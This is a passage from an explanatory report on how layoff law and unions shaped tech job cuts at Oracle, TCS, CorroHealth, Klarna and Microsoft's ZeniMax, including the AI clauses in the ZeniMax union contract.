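The law left Oracle largely free to choose whom to dismiss and did not require it to favour long-serving staff. An employer may not discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex or age. If it offers a group of workers severance in return for giving up age-discrimination claims, it must give those aged 40 or over the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select.

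Oracle also set the severance terms itself, basing them on length of service and capping them at 26 weeks' pay. Block paid 20 weeks plus one for each year of service, and Meta paid 16 weeks plus two for each year. An employee with ten years' service would therefore get 30 weeks at Block and 36 at Meta, more than Oracle would pay anyone. Oracle also cancelled unvested shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations*. Someone on $200,000 a year could get at most $100,000 in severance, while CXM reported that some people lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in shares.

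At least 90 Oracle employees signed a petition for better severance terms. They argued in *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* that their package was worse than those in similar layoffs elsewhere. Oracle refused to change it. The signatories had already lost their jobs, so they could not threaten to strike. They could have refused to sign the waiver of legal claims that employers usually require in return for severance, but they would probably have lost the money.

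For visa holders, the date employment ends can matter as much as the money, because their 60-day grace period starts then. Sixty days' notice on the payroll would double the time they have. In January 2026 Amazon offered 90 days of full pay and benefits before severance, which would give visa holders up to 150 days if they remained employees throughout. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes four people in this position. A lawsuit against Meta alleges discrimination involving AI, and the judge has asked for an explanation of the layoffs. Such lawsuits may be the only way for staff without a union to find out how their employer chose whom to lay off.

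Oracle began another round of layoffs on 14 September, two working days after disclosing an extra $700 million for restructuring (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). Like the imaginary insurer, Oracle had budgeted for the cuts before it told the people who would lose their jobs.

In October Oracle expanded a scheme that offered eligible American staff six weeks' severance to leave voluntarily (Chowdhury, 2026, *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers*). A union would probably have asked for volunteers before any compulsory layoffs, and for a better offer. Six weeks' pay will appeal mainly to people who already have another job in view, and not to long-serving employees who could expect more if Oracle laid them off later. American law does not require Oracle to give priority to anyone it dismissed if it hires again.

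### Tata Consultancy Services

In July 2025 TCS, India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 2% of its staff (12,261 of 613,069 people), mostly in middle and senior grades. According to TaxTMI, it described the cuts as part of becoming a "future-ready organisation", a plan that included deploying AI.

Groups of IT employees took their complaints to the labour authorities. KITU, a union for IT staff in the state of Karnataka, argued that mass layoffs needed government permission (siliconindia). After a complaint from another group, NITES, India's Chief Labour Commissioner called a meeting for 1 August. TCS replied by email instead of attending (Sharma, 2025, *TCS Misses Labour Ministry Meet, Offers Written Clarification*). The labour commissioner in Pune then summoned the company for 18 November over further complaints (Outlook Business, *Pune Labour Commissioner Summons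 TCS over Complaints of ‘Illegal’ Layoffs*). These steps made TCS answer questions, but they do not appear to have saved any jobs.

NITES and TCS disagreed on how many people had been laid off. NITES said the company had laid off 2,500 people in Pune without proper severance, a claim TCS called "purposefully mischievous" (Jaswal, 2025, *TCS refutes NITES' 'mass layoff' charge, calls it 'mischievous' 'inaccurate'*). TCS's head of human resources acknowledged about 6,000 dismissals across the company, according to StartupTalky's *TCS Summoned by Pune Labour Commissioner on ‘Unlawful Termination’ Complaints*.

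The state's labour minister later said TCS had laid off 376 of its 45,575 staff in Pune, based on what the company had told him. A third group, FITE, put the number at 2,000 to 2,500, according to People Matters' *TCS layoffs*. Much of the gap comes from a dispute over whether people who resigned chose to leave. TCS said more than 2,000 had left voluntarily, while FITE said the company had forced many of them out in "silent layoffs". Adding those 2,000 to the 376 gives a total within FITE's range.

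India's protections cover dismissals, not resignations. The Industrial Relations Code replaced the older law on 21 November 2025, according to Taxmann's *Govt. Notifies Nov. 21, 2025 for Enforcement of ‘Industrial Relations Code, 2020’* (2025). Under the text published by India Code, the government's database of laws, employers owe compensation when they end the job. A worker who signed a resignation letter would first have to show that it was not voluntary.

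Many IT staff count as workers under the Code, which covers technical work at any level of pay. A well-paid programmer therefore probably qualifies. The Code excludes people who mainly manage, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees (about $200) a month, so a team leader on an ordinary IT salary may have less protection than the programmers on the team. TCS told the minister that the Pune layoffs affected only middle and senior managers and had nothing to do with AI. If TCS described their jobs accurately, most of those laid off fall outside the Code's rules on dismissal.

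The Code normally requires an employer to dismiss the newest covered worker in a job category first, unless the employer records its reasons for choosing someone else. TCS was cutting mainly experienced staff, which could still be lawful because the rule compares people only within the same category.

The Code's strongest protection does not cover IT offices. PRS Legislative Research's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* notes that industrial establishments with 300 or more workers need permission before they cut jobs, but for this purpose the Code defines an industrial establishment as a factory, mine or plantation. TCS can therefore cut jobs without permission, even on campuses with more than 45,000 people. The older law had a similar limit, so KITU's argument about permission was probably weak.

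These rules do not apply to people TCS never hires. In June 2026, its chairman predicted that the company could have as many AI agents as employees within three years, and it planned to slow its hiring, according to India TV News' *TCS expects AI Agents to match human workforce within 3 years* (2026).

### A better settlement in Kerala

Staff at CorroHealth, an American health technology company, got more from the Indian authorities. In July 2026 the company closed its offices in the state of Kerala, and about 800 people lost their jobs. Most worked in medical coding, assigning standard codes to patients' diagnoses and treatments. HRKatha noted that AI now threatens this work, but the company told a court only that it had closed for reasons beyond its control.

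A district labour officer told CorroHealth to keep its staff on while talks took place. Two days later the Kerala High Court (2026) ruled that the company did not have to treat this as an order, but directed both sides to attempt conciliation. The South First (2026) reported that the state's labour minister said the cuts appeared unlawful and cited a rule for establishments with more than 300 workers. If she meant the rule requiring permission for job cuts, it does not cover offices.

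She may have had a better argument under the Code's rule that an undertaking with at least 50 workers must give the government 60 days' notice before it closes. CorroHealth's board resolution was dated 15 June, and staff had lost their jobs by early July. The court did not consider whether the company had broken the notice rule.

The talks produced a settlement of five months' gross salary, as People Matters' *CorroHealth to pay five months' salary to 850 laid-off employees* reported. Staff had already received two months' pay, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Salary dispute resolved* (2026), which brought the total to seven months. The statutory minimum is 15 days' pay for each year of service, so a worker would need about 14 years' service to be owed that much. The total also exceeds Oracle's maximum of 26 weeks. The state government had led the talks and unions had organised protests, so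 political pressure probably did more than the law to raise the payment, but the workers still lost their jobs.

### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna has a collective agreement and has still shrunk much faster than Oracle. It cut about 10% of its staff in 2022 and signed the agreement in late 2023, after unions threatened to strike. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 3,000 in 2025, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. Klarna attributed much of the decline to AI.

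A firm that shrinks by halting hiring does not have to give notice, choose whom to dismiss or pay severance. Average pay at Klarna rose sharply for those who stayed, while applicants lost out, as they did under the insurer's hiring freeze. The agreement probably did not cause Klarna to change its method, because the company stopped most hiring at around the time it signed. The agreement also covers only staff in Sweden.

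The agreement would matter more if Klarna wanted to dismiss people in Sweden. Swedish law would require it to negotiate with the unions before deciding on redundancies, whereas Oracle could decide first and tell staff afterwards. The table compares the main legal minimums.

| | United States | India, for staff who count as workers | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff | 60 days for large layoffs at one site | One month, or pay instead | One to six months, depending on service |
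| Order of dismissal | Employer's choice, without unlawful discrimination | Usually the newest first within a category | Usually the newest first, unless an agreement changes this |
| Severance | None | 15 days' pay per year of service | None |
| Priority if the employer hires again | None | One year | Nine months |

Oracle's severance, capped at 26 weeks, is more generous than Swedish law, which requires none. A Swedish employee with ten years' service would instead get six months' notice on full pay, and could look for work while still employed.

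### ZeniMax

The clearest American exception is ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft. In January 2023 about 300 of its quality assurance staff, who test games for faults, formed a union. Microsoft had promised to stay neutral, and it recognised the union after an outside party confirmed that a majority wanted one. Microsoft's neutrality removed one of the largest obstacles to organising, but few other technology companies have promised the same.

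The union reached a tentative agreement on AI later that year and a full contract in 2025. According to Axios, the terms require AI to support workers, not replace them, and require ZeniMax to negotiate before it introduces new tools. The union's own account, in CODE-CWA's announcement of the tentative agreement, suggests that ZeniMax has a narrower duty to give notice when AI may affect members' work and to bargain over those effects if the union asks.

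If ZeniMax bought software that could find most faults in a game without human testers, the union could demand talks on severance, retraining and workloads. It could also argue that replacing testers breaks the commitment to use AI to increase "human ingenuity and capacities" without harming workers. The union's summary mentions no ban on AI layoffs, so that argument would depend on how an arbitrator read a general statement of purpose.

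The agreement also requires AI to be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. Microsoft had already published much the same six principles for its own use of AI. Putting them in a contract may let the union enforce them, as Politico's journalists did with their employer's ethical standards.

The ZeniMax union brought in 77 contractors who worked there through another company. NABET-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI* reported that 23 would get permanent jobs and 54 would become temporary employees once the contract took effect. All 77 gained paid holidays and sick leave. Contracting makes organising harder, and CODE-CWA calls it "exceedingly rare" for a union to include contractors alongside direct employees, but ZeniMax shows that it can be done.

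The full contract took more than two years to negotiate. It includes pay rises and job security measures, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*. Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* describes it as Microsoft's first union contract in the United States. The contract covers only a few hundred of the company's more than 200,000 employees. Game testers tend to earn less than software engineers and have fewer other options, so they had more reason to organise.

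### Organising since 2025

In August 2025, more than 450 developers working on Microsoft's Diablo games also formed a union with the Communications Workers of America. They include engineers and designers, who are closer to the typical software worker than testers are. If their first contract takes as long as the one at ZeniMax, they will not have it until late 2027. Until then, they can bargain but have no AI clause to enforce.

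Microsoft has continued to cut jobs since recognising unions. It announced about 9,000 layoffs in July 2025, many of them in its games business. Unions there can bargain over the effects of such cuts but have not won the power to veto them.

Outside the games industry, Fern's "groundswell" is hard to measure. Reiber, Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that American workers petition for union elections at almost double the rate of four years earlier, and that nearly half would vote for a union, but these figures cover all industries. Among large US technology companies, Microsoft is unusual in having signed a contract that covers AI.

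### Whether scarcity was the real protection

IT workers may have lost their protection because the job market weakened rather than because they lacked a union. On this view, engineers had good pay and generous severance while companies competed for them, and will have both again when demand recovers.

Two studies cited by SIEPR found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared that November. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who learn more slowly when they rarely see their colleagues. Employment among older developers held up without union contracts, presumably because employers still needed their experience. The market may already be recovering, since job postings grew faster for software developers than for other occupations over the past year.

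Scarcity does not fully explain severance terms, though. Oracle, Meta and Block cut jobs in broadly the same market, but their terms differed widely. None had to negotiate severance with a union, so each decided for itself how much to pay. A more profitable company might pay more, as might one that cared about its reputation with future recruits.

AI could also weaken senior engineers' bargaining power, even if demand for software keeps growing, by helping beginners do more of what seniors can do. In one experiment, programmers who used an AI coding tool finished tasks 56% faster, and the less experienced gained most. Another study found improvements of 10% to 30%, depending on the company. So far, the payroll data do not show seniors losing bargaining power.

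The two explanations predict different things for the next downturn. Workers protected by scarcity lose that protection when employers can easily find replacements. Works councils protected German production workers most under those conditions. A contract binds the employer until it expires, even if the job market weakens. Engineers would find it easiest to win a strong contract while employers were struggling to hire, but in past booms they saw the least need for one.
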